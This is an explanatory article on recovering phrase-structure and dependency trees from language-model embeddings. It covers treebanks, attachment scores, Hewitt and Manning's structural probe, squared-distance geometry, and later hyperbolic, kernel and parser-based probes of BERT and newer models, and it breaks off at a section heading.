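# Reading phrase-structure trees and dependency graphs out of neural network embeddings

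## Word vectors, phrase-structure trees and dependency graphs

A language model represents each word of a sentence as a list of numbers called a vector. Linguists usually represent the same sentence as a tree that records which words belong together. Researchers in computational linguistics have tried to recover such trees from the vectors to learn how much grammar a network acquires from text alone. They use two older methods of sentence analysis. Phrase-structure trees group words into nested phrases, and dependency graphs link words directly to one another.

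These networks are trained without syntax trees. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and most of the early studies examined, learned mainly by filling in words that its trainers had hidden. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word. Li (2022) observes in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* that such models manipulate large matrices of real numbers and have no basis in any linguistic theory.

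There is still reason to expect word vectors to encode grammar. Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who lacks food, so the next sentence is likely to say that the chef stocked up on ingredients. A model that links "was" to "chef" rather than to "store" will predict that continuation better.

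Most of the evidence comes from English and from BERT and its variants. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of transformers, the type of network to which BERT and GPT-2 belong. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results they collected (BERT alone for 30%), and 69% of the articles deal only with English.

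### One vector per word at every layer

A word's vector is also called its embedding. Older systems such as word2vec stored a single embedding for each word in the vocabulary, so "chase" had the same vector as a noun and as a verb. BERT and its successors take in a whole sentence and compute a contextual embedding for each word, which depends on the other words in the sentence.

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. BERT and GPT-2 add a second vector that encodes the token's position. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, every vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through twelve blocks, each with two steps. If we leave out some rescaling, the steps for token $i$ of a sentence with $n$ tokens are

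$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + A(x_1,\dots,x_n)_i \qquad\text{and then}\qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + F(x_i).$$

$A$ is the attention module, which computes a weighted mixture of information from the tokens of the sentence. $F$ is a small feed-forward network applied to each token separately, so information moves between words only through attention. In BERT, it moves in both directions. In GPT-2, attention for token $i$ covers only the tokens up to $i$, so in "The cats in cities chase the mice" the vector for "cats" contains nothing about "chase", while the vector for "chase" may contain much about "cats".

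A layer is one stage of this processing, normally one block, and produces a new vector for every word. Researchers read the layers separately and compare them. Graichen and colleagues found that, among 56 studies reporting where syntactic information was easiest to extract, the middle layers came up most often. "Middle" is a loose term here: in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) recovered trees best from BERT-base partway through the eighth of its twelve blocks. In GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion parameters, the best point was after the eighth of 28 blocks.

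A tokenizer may split one word into several tokens. If it splits "cities" into "cit" and "ies", the network produces two vectors for what is one word in the linguist's tree. Researchers usually average the vectors number by number, so (2, 0) and (4, 2) become (3, 1). Hewitt and Manning (2019) did this for BERT in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They described their results as a lower bound because a better way of combining the vectors might preserve more information. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses the plain average at every layer, and Vigneaux and colleagues use a weighted one.

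### Two ways to draw a sentence

In a phrase-structure tree, also known as a constituency tree, words combine into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, up to the whole sentence. Brackets can stand in for the drawing:

```
[S [NP [NP The cats] [PP in [NP cities]]]
   [VP chase [NP the mice]]]
```

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, PP for prepositional phrase and VP for verb phrase. Each pair of brackets marks a group of words that forms a unit. "The cats in cities" is a unit, and "they" can replace it. No pair of brackets encloses just "cities chase", because those two words are adjacent but don't form a unit.

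Noam Chomsky gave this kind of analysis its modern form in 1956. He defined a phrase-structure grammar by a finite vocabulary, a finite set of initial strings and a finite set of rules of the form X → Y, which allow string X to be replaced by string Y. The main rules for the running sentence are S → NP VP, NP → NP PP, PP → P NP and VP → V NP, where P is a preposition and V a verb. Further rules turn an NP into a noun with or without an article. Because NP occurs on both sides of NP → NP PP, the rule can apply to its own output, so a finite grammar can generate "the cats in cities in deserts" and similar phrases of unlimited length.

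Dependency grammar does without the phrases. Its modern versions go back mainly to the French linguist Lucien Tesnière, whose *Éléments de syntaxe structurale* appeared in 1959, five years after his death. Tesnière rejected the division of the clause into subject and predicate, which he regarded as a leftover from logic, and put the verb at the top. A dependency tree has the words themselves as its nodes and joins them by labelled arcs. Under Universal Dependencies (UD), the annotation scheme now in widest use across languages, the running sentence has six:

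- chase → cats (nsubj, the subject)
- cats → The (det, a determiner)
- cats → cities (nmod, a noun that modifies a noun)
- cities → in (case, here a preposition)
- chase → mice (obj, the object)
- mice → the (det)

The word before the arrow is the head, and the word after it is the dependent. De Marneffe and Nivre (2019) note that some authors prefer "governor" and "modifier". "Chase" has no head and is the root. Every other word has exactly one head, so a seven-word sentence has six arcs.

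The two trees share much of their information, but each contains something the other lacks. Only the phrase-structure tree has a node for "chase the mice", the predicate that Tesnière objected to. The dependency tree explicitly marks "cats" as the subject, whereas in the phrase-structure tree the reader infers this from the noun phrase's position directly under S. The phrase-structure tree is also larger, with seven phrase nodes in addition to the seven words, and a transformer computes no separate vector for any of those phrases.

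### Distance along the line and distance in the tree

Two words can be close in a sentence and far apart in its dependency tree. Linear distance counts word positions, so neighbouring words are at distance 1. Tree distance counts the arcs on the path between two words in the tree. The distances from "chase" are as follows.

| Word | Linear distance | Tree distance |
|---|---|---|
| The | 4 | 2 |
| cats | 3 | 1 |
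| in | 2 | 3 |
| cities | 1 | 2 |
| the | 1 | 2 |
| mice | 2 | 1 |

"Cities" is next to "chase" but two arcs away from it, by way of "cats". Only one arc separates "cats" from "chase", although they are three positions apart. English verb forms follow the tree, so if "cats" becomes "cat", the verb must become "chases", even though the plural "cities" is still next to it.

The distances between words in a tree are enough to recover the tree, except for the directions and labels of its arcs. The seven words form 21 pairs, and joining the six pairs at distance 1 gives the tree. The word "embedding" has two meanings here. It can mean a word's vector, as above, but Hewitt and Manning also use a sense taken from work on graphs, in which embedding a tree in a space means giving every node a point so that the geometry of the points approximates the geometry of the tree. A network always has word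 vectors, but whether they embed the tree in this sense is an empirical question. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced, tests this by comparing distances between vectors with distances between words in the tree.

### Treebanks and the decisions behind them

Such a test needs correct trees to compare against. These are called gold trees, and they come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences annotated by linguists. The standard treebank for English is the Penn Treebank, which includes articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. Its annotators drew phrase structures, and researchers later wrote a procedure to convert these into dependency trees. The version that Vigneaux and colleagues use has about 800,000 arcs for training, with separate sections for development and the final test.

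For other languages, most researchers use UD. De Marneffe, Manning and colleagues set out its linguistic theory in *Universal Dependencies*. Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks* lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release. The May 2026 release contains 2.3 million sentences and about 37 million tokens (Universal Dependencies, 2026).

Annotators are less certain than the word "gold" suggests. They must decide what counts as one word and where a phrase attaches. In "The cats chase the mice in cities", for example, "in cities" may describe the mice or the chasing. They must also decide which word of a group is its head, and annotation schemes have different rules for this. The Universal Dependencies guideline page *Syntax* says that relations hold primarily between content words, with function words such as prepositions attached to them as leaves. Under this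 rule, the phrase "cats in cities" has the edges cats → cities and cities → in.

The older Stanford labels in Vigneaux and colleagues' treebank put the preposition between the two nouns (cats → in → cities), as does Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, a variant of UD. Although the sentence and its meaning stay the same, "cities" is now three arcs from "chase" instead of two, and "in" is two arcs away instead of three.

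Hewitt and Manning call some of these decisions somewhat arbitrary, namely those about prepositions, articles and auxiliary verbs. They think one advantage of working with distances is that the vectors can differ from the annotators' choices here and still encode roughly the same overall structure. The structure is only roughly the same because, as the example shows, changing a head also changes some of the distances.

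### Probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a linguistic property from a network's vectors while the network stays frozen. Researchers typically feed the sentences of a treebank through the network, collect the vectors at some layer, train the probe to predict the gold annotation from them, and test it on held-out sentences. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs by their vectors at layer 5, then layer 5 contains information about parts of speech.

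This sounds like building a parser, a program that assigns trees to sentences. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) attributes the main difference to the researcher's purpose. Someone building a parser wants the best possible trees, while someone building a probe wants to know what the vectors already contained. A powerful probe can make that harder to determine. Suppose the vectors contained only the identity and position of each word. A large network trained on 800,000 arcs could learn from them, among other things, that articles attach to a following noun and that nouns before a verb are often its subject. It would produce decent trees, but we would learn little about the vectors from its success.

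Researchers therefore keep probes simple, and usually linear. A linear map computes each output number as a weighted sum of the input numbers, with the same weights for every word in every sentence. It can stretch some directions in the space and discard others. Applied to the vector of "cities" alone, it can reveal whether a preposition came before the word only if the network has already put that information in the vector. The map that Vigneaux and colleagues fit to BERT-base goes from 768 numbers to 64, so it has 49,152 adjustable weights.

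Hewitt and Manning grant that a deep network would almost certainly recover more accurate trees than their linear map does. They chose to test a strict hypothesis about the form in which the tree is present. A failure would have counted against that form only, since the information might have been there in a form that no linear map can extract. The Stanford NLP Group concedes in its post that a probe cannot settle whether a model has learned a phenomenon, only whether the model encodes it in a way that this particular probe can extract. The same caution applies to one of the review's headline figures, that 85% of 147 studies with probes reported recovering syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues themselves suspect that publication bias accounts for part of that figure.

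### Scoring a recovered tree

Three scores are in common use. UUAS, the undirected unlabelled attachment score, is the share of gold arcs that the recovered tree also contains, ignoring direction and label. UAS, the unlabelled attachment score, is the share of words attached to the right head. LAS, the labelled attachment score, is the share of words attached to the right head with the right label.

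Suppose a method treats "cities" as the subject of "chase", makes "cats" a dependent of "cities", and labels "mice" as an indirect object (iobj). The remaining arcs are correct.

| Gold arc | In the recovered tree | UUAS | UAS | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chase → cats (nsubj) | missing | no | no | no |
| cats → cities (nmod) | cities → cats | yes | no | no |
| chase → mice (obj) | chase → mice (iobj) | yes | yes | no |
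| cats → The (det) | same | yes | yes | yes |
| cities → in (case) | same | yes | yes | yes |
| mice → the (det) | same | yes | yes | yes |
| **Score** | | **5/6 = 83%** | **4/6 = 67%** | **3/6 = 50%** |

This count leaves out the root, which has no head among the words. Parser evaluations normally include the root, which would make the UAS 5/7. Probe studies also tend to ignore punctuation. For a whole treebank, Vigneaux and colleagues divide the total number of recovered arcs by the total number of gold arcs, so a long sentence counts for more than a short one.

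Much of the literature reports UUAS because its methods recover only undirected, unlabeled links between words. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) points out that the distance between two words can show that they are linked but not which is the head.

UUAS is a lenient measure. The tree in the table gets the subject of the sentence wrong and still scores 83%. A correct UD tree would also score 83% if the gold tree followed the Stanford convention for "in", because one of the six arcs would differ. Even joining each word to its neighbour, without using any grammar, recovers three of the six arcs in the running sentence, and Hewitt and Manning measured 48.9% for this baseline on the Penn Treebank.

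The average also doesn't show which arcs a method finds. In the development section that Vigneaux and colleagues use, four relations make up about 42% of all arcs: the links from a word to its preposition, from a preposition to its noun, from a noun to its article, and from a noun to another noun in compounds such as "city cats". Links between a main verb and the verb of an adverbial clause, as between "flee" and "bark" in "The cats flee because dogs bark", make up less than 1%, so a probe could miss all of them and lose less than a point.

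## Tree distance read as distance between word vectors

A word's vector encodes the word's meaning, position and inflection, all of which affect how far apart two vectors are. The raw distances may therefore be a poor guide to the tree even if the vectors encode it. Hewitt and Manning looked for a part of the space where distances depend only on the tree. Their structural probe is a single matrix, B, which maps each word vector to a new point. They adjusted B to bring the squared distances between points as close as possible to the number of arcs between the words in the tree.

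### Fitting the matrix

An invented example shows what such a matrix can do. Each vector has three numbers: "cats" is (1, 0, 9), "cities" is (1, 1, 2) and "chase" is (0, 0, 2). The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. It is 2 for "cities" and "chase" and 50 for each of the other two pairs, so "chase" appears to be linked to "cities" rather than "cats". If B drops the third number, which here has nothing to do with syntax, the vectors become (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). "Cats" is then at squared distance 1 from both of the other words, and those two are at squared distance 2 from each other, as in the dependency tree.

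In general, $h_i$ is the vector of word $i$ and has $m$ numbers (768 in BERT-base). B has $k$ rows and $m$ columns, so $Bh_i$ is a point with $k$ coordinates. The probe's squared distance is

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert Bh_i - Bh_j\rVert^2 = (B(h_i-h_j))^\top (B(h_i-h_j)).$$

Like any linear map, B can also mix and rescale coordinates.

Training consists of finding the B that minimises

$$\sum_{s} \frac{1}{n_s^{2}}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,T_{ij}-D_{ij}\,\right|.$$

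Here $T_{ij}$ is the tree distance between words $i$ and $j$ of sentence $s$, $D_{ij}$ is the probe's squared distance between them, and $n_s$ is the number of words in the sentence. The inner sum adds the errors over all pairs of words. A 40-word sentence has far more pairs than a 10-word one, so Hewitt and Manning divided this sum by $n_s^2$ to keep long sentences from dominating. They fitted B by gradient descent, which changes the matrix in small steps that reduce the error, using batches of 20 sentences and at most 40 passes through the training data.

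This requires more of the vectors than parsing does. A parser only has to find the head of each word, which means six arcs for "The cats in cities chase the mice". The loss covers all 21 pairs of words, including "in" and the second "the", which are five arcs apart and have no direct grammatical relation. Hewitt and Manning wanted to know whether the space as a whole encodes the tree distance between any two words.

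### From distances to a tree

On a new sentence, the probe predicts distances such as 1.2 or 2.7 and seldom exactly 1 or 2, so joining the pairs at distance 1 won't recover the tree. Hewitt and Manning instead compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm, a standard way to find it, starts from any word and keeps adding the outside word closest to a word already in the tree, which takes six steps for a seven-word sentence.

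Suppose the squared distances are 1.0 for "cats" and "cities", 1.4 for "cats" and "chase", and 1.9 for "cities" and "chase". The spanning tree over these three words keeps the two shorter links, and those links are correct even though 1.4 is well above the true value of 1. Any change to the distances that preserves their order also preserves the tree.

The links in a spanning tree have no direction, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict depth, the number of arcs between a word and the root. In the running sentence, "chase" has depth 0, "cats" and "mice" have depth 1, "cities" and both articles have depth 2, and "in" has depth 3. The second probe has its own matrix $B$, fitted so that the squared length of the mapped vector, $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$, matches the word's depth. The word with the shortest mapped vector is the predicted root. For any two linked words, the one with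 the longer mapped vector is the dependent, so "cities" is a dependent of "cats".

### Scores for ELMo, BERT and the baselines

Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank's standard sections, with the trees in the older Stanford scheme. They probed both sizes of BERT, as well as ELMo, a slightly older model. ELMo builds its contextual vectors by running LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one word at a time, in both directions. Its layer 0 comes before the LSTMs and depends only on how the word is spelled.

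High scores would mean little if the probe could extract trees from any vectors, so they compared the models with four baselines. "Linear" joins each word to the next. ELMo0 is ELMo's layer 0, which has no information about context or position. Decay0 replaces each word's ELMo0 vector with a weighted average of all the ELMo0 vectors in the sentence, where the weight halves with each position of distance from the word. Proj0 feeds the ELMo0 vectors through an untrained LSTM layer of ELMo's size, with random weights, which mixes in context.

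| Vectors | UUAS | Root found | Distance correlation | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo0 | 26.8 | 54.3% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Linear | 48.9 | 2.9% | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Decay0 | 51.7 | 54.3% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Proj0 | 59.8 | 64.4% | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0% | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4% | 0.86 | 0.88 |
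| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1% | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The correlations are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings and equal 1 when the order is the same. For distance, Hewitt and Manning rank the other words in the sentence by their distance from a given word, once in the gold tree and once according to the probe. They average the correlations over sentences of equal length and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words. Researchers often abbreviate this score as DSpr.

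Proj0 is the most useful baseline because it has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer and lacks only the training. ELMo's first layer scores 17 UUAS points higher, and that gap is a better measure of what ELMo learned than its score of 77.0. When Hewitt and Manning inspected the Proj0 trees, they found mostly simple departures from the chain that links each word to the next. The table has no equivalent baseline for BERT, since they did not include a BERT with random weights. ELMo0 does better on depth than on distance. It finds the root of more than half the sentences, presumably because the form of a word is often enough to mark it as a likely main verb.

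The trees take up a small part of the space. Hewitt and Manning varied $k$, the number of coordinates after mapping, and found that UUAS stopped improving beyond 64 or 128, although the original vectors have 768 or 1,024 coordinates. They noted "with curiosity" that all three models needed about the same $k$, but did not explain why.

Hewitt also tried the distances on subject-verb agreement. In the Stanford NLP Group post, he used four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb, and mapped the vectors from layer 16 of BERT-large. The subject and verb stayed close together throughout. This largely held even when he gave the verb the wrong, plural form, so the model was probably doing more than pairing the verb with a noun of the same number. The trees contained errors, including an article attached to a verb, which he says a parser would never do. The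 four sentences only illustrate the pattern, and he leaves a proper study to others.

### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better. They said they did not know why, but suspected that it had to do with how the error changes during training. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) gave a geometrical reason in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*. Squared distances can reproduce all trees, while ordinary distances cannot reproduce most of them.

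Straight-line distances between word vectors can exactly match tree distances only if the tree is a chain, in which no word has more than two neighbours. In the running sentence, "cats" has three neighbours, "The", "cities" and "chase", each one arc from "cats" and two arcs from the other two. If straight-line distances equalled these numbers, "The" and "cities" would be 2 apart and each 1 from "cats", so "cats" would have to be the midpoint between them. By the same reasoning, "cats" would be the midpoint between "The" and "chase". But then "cities" and "chase" would be at the same point, directly opposite "The", and their distance would be 0 instead of 2, however many dimensions the vectors have.

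When squared distance between word vectors equals tree distance, consecutive steps along a path in the tree are at right angles, rather than in a straight line as they would be with ordinary distance. If the steps from "cats" to "The" and from "cats" to "cities" have length 1 and are perpendicular, the squared distance between "The" and "cities" is 1 + 1 = 2 by the Pythagorean theorem. Coenen and colleagues therefore call an arrangement in which squared distance equals tree distance a "Pythagorean embedding".

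They prove that every tree has one by constructing it. The proof places the root at the origin and gives each arc a direction perpendicular to all the others. For the running sentence, the six axes stand for the arcs chase → cats, cats → The, cats → cities, cities → in, chase → mice and mice → the, in that order. Each word's point is its head's point plus one unit along the axis of the arc between them.

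| Word | Point | Squared length |
|---|---|---|
| chase | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| cats | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| cities | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 |
| in | (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| mice | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| the | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 |

"Cities" and "chase" differ by 1 in two coordinates, so their squared distance is 2. "In" and the second "the" differ by 1 in five coordinates, so their squared distance is 5, and the path between them (in, cities, cats, chase, mice, the) has five arcs. Squared distance equals path length for every pair, because the arcs that two words share on the way down from the root cancel out when we subtract their vectors, and each arc on the path between them adds exactly 1. The squared lengths in the last column are the depths of the words, so this one arrangement would satisfy both of Hewitt and Manning's probes.

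Representing the exact tree of an $n$-word sentence takes $n-1$ perpendicular directions, so $k = 64$ is enough for any sentence of up to 65 words, which covers nearly all newspaper sentences. This may partly explain why the scores for all three models stop rising at about $k = 64$, though nobody has shown it.

A network doesn't need a separate axis for every arc, because two random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. If each word's point were its head's point plus a random vector of length about 1, squared distances would still be close to tree distances, and placing a word would require only its head's position. Coenen and colleagues offer this as a simple model of the geometry and don't claim to have observed BERT building its vectors this way.

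They also considered other exponents. The square is the lowest power that works for every tree, because for any power below 2 some trees have no exact arrangement, such as a centre with enough neighbours. An older theorem by the mathematician Isaac Schoenberg shows that an arrangement always exists for powers above 2, but they know of no simple way to describe it.

A drawback of squaring is that squared distances can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Three points in a row at intervals of 1 have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, so the route through the middle point adds up to 2 while the direct route is 4. As Hewitt and Manning point out, this does not affect their scores, because taking square roots after training preserves the order of the distances and therefore the spanning tree.

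BERT comes close to the exact arrangement, in which every arc has a squared length of 1. Coenen and colleagues applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to layer 16 of BERT-large and averaged the squared length for each grammatical relation. The averages run from about 1.2, for verb particles (the "up" of "give up") and adverbial clauses, to about 2.5, for passive auxiliaries and a few other relations. The researchers also found that prepositions are unexpectedly close to the words they relate to. Because random error would not vary so consistently with the type of relation, they infer that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative aspect that dependency grammar lacks. The probe may also contribute to the pattern, because it uses one matrix for all relations and the frequent ones influence its training most.

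### Turning the axes

The matrix B is hard to interpret because each of its rows mixes all the numbers of the vector. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, split it into simpler parts. Any matrix is the product of a rotation, a scaling of each axis and a second rotation (allowing for reflections). The second rotation doesn't change the distances between points, so one can omit it. This leaves a new set of perpendicular axes with one weight for each. An axis with a weight of zero has no effect on the predicted tree distances.

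The new probe can express exactly the same distances as the original, and it performed about as well on BERT-large, with a distance correlation of 0.842 against 0.843 on the English Web Treebank with UD trees. Its advantage is that the weights show which axes it uses. Only 189 of the 1,024 axes had a weight above zero for distance, and 137 for depth. When Limisiewicz and Mareček added a penalty that pushed more weights to zero, the distance correlation was still 0.835 with 76 axes, but it fell to 0.784 with 21 and 0.746 with 14. Depth needs far fewer axes. A single axis gave a correlation of 0.822, compared with 0.858 for all 137, so BERT-large encodes a word's depth in the tree almost along one line.

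The rotation is essential. When Limisiewicz and Mareček kept the original axes and fitted only the weights, the distance correlation dropped to 0.513, so no selection of BERT's own coordinates contains the tree. They also trained probes for several properties with a shared rotation. Of the 62 axes the depth probe used, the distance probe also used 48, as one would expect if both properties come from the same arrangement. Neither shared an axis with the probe for lexical hypernymy, the relation between a word and a more general one, such as "cat" and "animal".

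To check for memorisation, they trained the probes on randomly generated trees, which a probe can learn only by storing the training data. The original probe reached a correlation of 0.242 for random distances and 0.206 for random depths, while the rotated version reached 0.220 and 0.136. All four correlations are low, and the rotated version memorises somewhat less.

### Curved space

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* that trees fit more naturally into hyperbolic space than into flat space. In a tree where every node has two children, the number of nodes doubles with each level. The volume of a ball in hyperbolic space also grows exponentially with its radius, while in flat space it grows much more slowly. Their probe maps BERT's vectors to a 64-dimensional hyperbolic ball and fits the squared hyperbolic distances to tree distances, with the same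 kind of loss and on the same treebank.

| Vectors | UUAS, flat space | UUAS, hyperbolic space |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo0 | 26.8 | 25.8 |
| Linear | 48.9 | 45.7 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 |

Chen and colleagues put more weight on where their probe improves than on how much. It improves only on the contextual vectors and does slightly worse on the two baselines, whereas a probe that had simply become a better parser should improve on all inputs. The gains are largest for long sentences and for types of arc that span many words. Chen and colleagues also varied the curvature of the space. The best value was about −1, and the scores converged on those of the flat probe as the curvature approached 0, where the space becomes flat.

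Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT's syntax may have a non-Euclidean geometry and that flat probes underestimate it. Coenen and colleagues' theorem weakens the argument that flat space lacks room for trees, because squared distances in a flat space can represent any tree exactly, given enough dimensions, and Hewitt and Manning allowed 768 or 1,024. The hyperbolic probe may instead do better because it bends the space in a way that no linear map can, which may let it pick up information that is present in a less direct form. Chen and colleagues tested two baselines that mix in no context, but not Proj0, which mixes in context without training and would have been the harder test.

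### Kernels, and what the training rewards

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, saw no reason why BERT should encode trees in a form that suits a linear map. They wanted to allow for non-linear forms without making the probe larger, and used kernels to do so. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two vectors as if they had first gone through some non-linear transformation, which one never has to compute. The number of adjustable weights stays the same. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the squared distance becomes

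$$2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert Bh_i-Bh_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale.

They used multilingual BERT, a version trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, and up to 12,000 sentences per language from UD treebanks.

| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | Distance correlation, linear | Distance correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
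| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The RBF kernel raised UUAS in all six languages. A polynomial kernel raised it only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in all six. White and colleagues infer that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly. They add that the RBF formula resembles the one BERT uses to compute attention weights, if the mapped vectors all have length 1.

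The inference is doubtful because the RBF distance rises whenever the linear distance $\lVert Bh_i-Bh_j\rVert$ rises. With $\sigma = 1$, linear squared distances of 1, 2 and 5 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.84. Their order stays the same, and a spanning tree depends only on the order. Putting the matrix that White and colleagues found with the RBF kernel into the ordinary linear probe would therefore produce identical trees and the same UUAS. So a linear map that yields the better trees exists, but the ordinary training fails to find it.

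The RBF kernel's squared distance can never exceed 2, so it cannot match a tree distance of 5, and moving two distant words further apart barely changes the loss. Training therefore concentrates on words that are close together. White and colleagues give this as a likely reason why the RBF probe does well on UUAS, which depends on neighbours, but has the best distance correlation of the four probes in only two languages.

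The result also lacks an independent replication. Pal and Pawar (2024) report in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* that they could not reproduce the kernel probes because the description left unclear how to compute the distance. They designed their own variant, which transforms each vector separately before comparing them. It raised UUAS from 66.7 to 69.7 on the last layer of BERT, but only from 60.1 to 60.8 on BERT-large.

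### A parser with the same matrix

The effect of the training goal is easiest to see when nothing else changes. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, took Hewitt and Manning's distance, with the same matrix B and the same number of weights, and replaced the loss with one from an existing type of parser, the structured perceptron. For a sentence with gold tree $t$, this loss is

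$$\sum_{(i,j)\in t} d_B(h_i,h_j)\;-\;\min_{t'}\sum_{(i,j)\in t'} d_B(h_i,h_j).$$

The first term is the total length of the gold tree's arcs, and the second is the total length of the minimum spanning tree. Suppose the distances are 1.0 between "cats" and "cities", 1.4 between "cats" and "chase", and 0.9 between "cities" and "chase". The gold arcs link "cats" to each of the other two words and add up to 2.4. The spanning tree wrongly links "chase" to "cities" instead of "cats" and adds up to 1.9, so the loss is 0.5. Training draws "cats" and "chase" together and pushes "cities" and "chase" apart. Once "chase" is closer to "cats" than to "cities", the loss is zero and the adjustment stops, whatever the exact distances are. The structural probe's loss would continue to push these two distances towards their gold tree values of 1 and 2.

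Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained both versions on multilingual BERT for Arabic, Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Japanese, Korean, Tamil and Turkish. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine languages, including English, where the difference was 11.1 points. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine, and the parser's was particularly low in Japanese and Arabic.

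Each method does best on the score that resembles its training. UUAS measures only whether a method gets the nearest neighbours right, so a method can score 100 by sorting pairs into "near" and "far". Distance correlation covers all pairs, so it penalises a method that puts "in" as close to the second "the" as to "cats", even if every arc is correct. The parser's training does not penalise that mistake.

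Hall Maudslay and colleagues nearly eliminated the difference in distance correlation by discarding the raw distances of both the parser and the structural probe, building each one's spanning tree, and counting arcs along it. The remaining difference averaged 0.0006 in the parser's favour. A good tree thus yields good distances, but good distances did not, on average, yield equally good trees. Partly for this reason, they tentatively recommend UUAS, which parsing researchers have long used and understand well. More generally, they see no reason to design special methods for probing when a small parser will do.

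One of their reviewers objected that the parser's loss requires the answer to be a tree, so the results can't show whether the vectors contained a tree in the first place. They replied that the structural probe learns from the same gold trees, presented as a table of distances. The reply is fair with respect to the training data, but the structural probe can fail in a way that the parser cannot, since its distances may not fit any tree. Hewitt and Manning set out to test the stronger claim that the distances between all pairs of words match those in a tree, so the distance correlation is the more relevant score for their hypothesis. The parser gives the better estimate of how many arcs a linear map can recover, and it shows that the structural probe's UUAS is too low.

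### The clearest layers, and newer models

The tree is clearest in the middle layers or a little above. Hewitt and Manning got their best results from layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base, layers 15 and 16 of 24 in BERT-large, and the first of ELMo's two LSTM layers. Chen and colleagues found that the hyperbolic probe's performance rises and falls in the same way across the layers of BERT-base, so the pattern doesn't depend on the probe's geometry. In BERT-large, Limisiewicz and Mareček found that dependency trees peaked around layers 16 to 18, hypernymy around layers 6 to 8, and word position earlier still. The early peak for position makes sense because BERT adds position to the vectors before the first layer.

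This also helps explain why scores vary so much between papers. Hall Maudslay and colleagues and White and colleagues read the final layer, where the tree is less distinct than in earlier layers. Their comparisons between methods are still valid, since both methods use the same vectors, but their UUAS figures are weak evidence of how much syntax BERT encodes in its best layer.

Newer and much larger models show the same pattern across layers. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* reports peak UUAS between 56% and 67% on the UD English Web Treebank for 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. These scores are not directly comparable with BERT-large's 82.5%. The 2019 probes recovered Stanford trees for newspaper prose, whereas the newer ones recovered UD trees for web text, and the two schemes assign different heads to prepositions and other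 function words. The newer models, like GPT-2, also compute each word's vector without the words that follow it.

Pal and Pawar's linear probe is a closer comparison because they used the same web treebank. Their scores of 66.7 for the last layer of BERT and 60.1 for BERT-large both fall within the range of the 13 newer models. Details of training and scoring may differ, so the comparison can't establish which models encode more syntax. But the overlap suggests that much of the apparent drop since 2019 comes from the treebank and the choice of layer.

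## Heads and relation labels read from the direction between vectors

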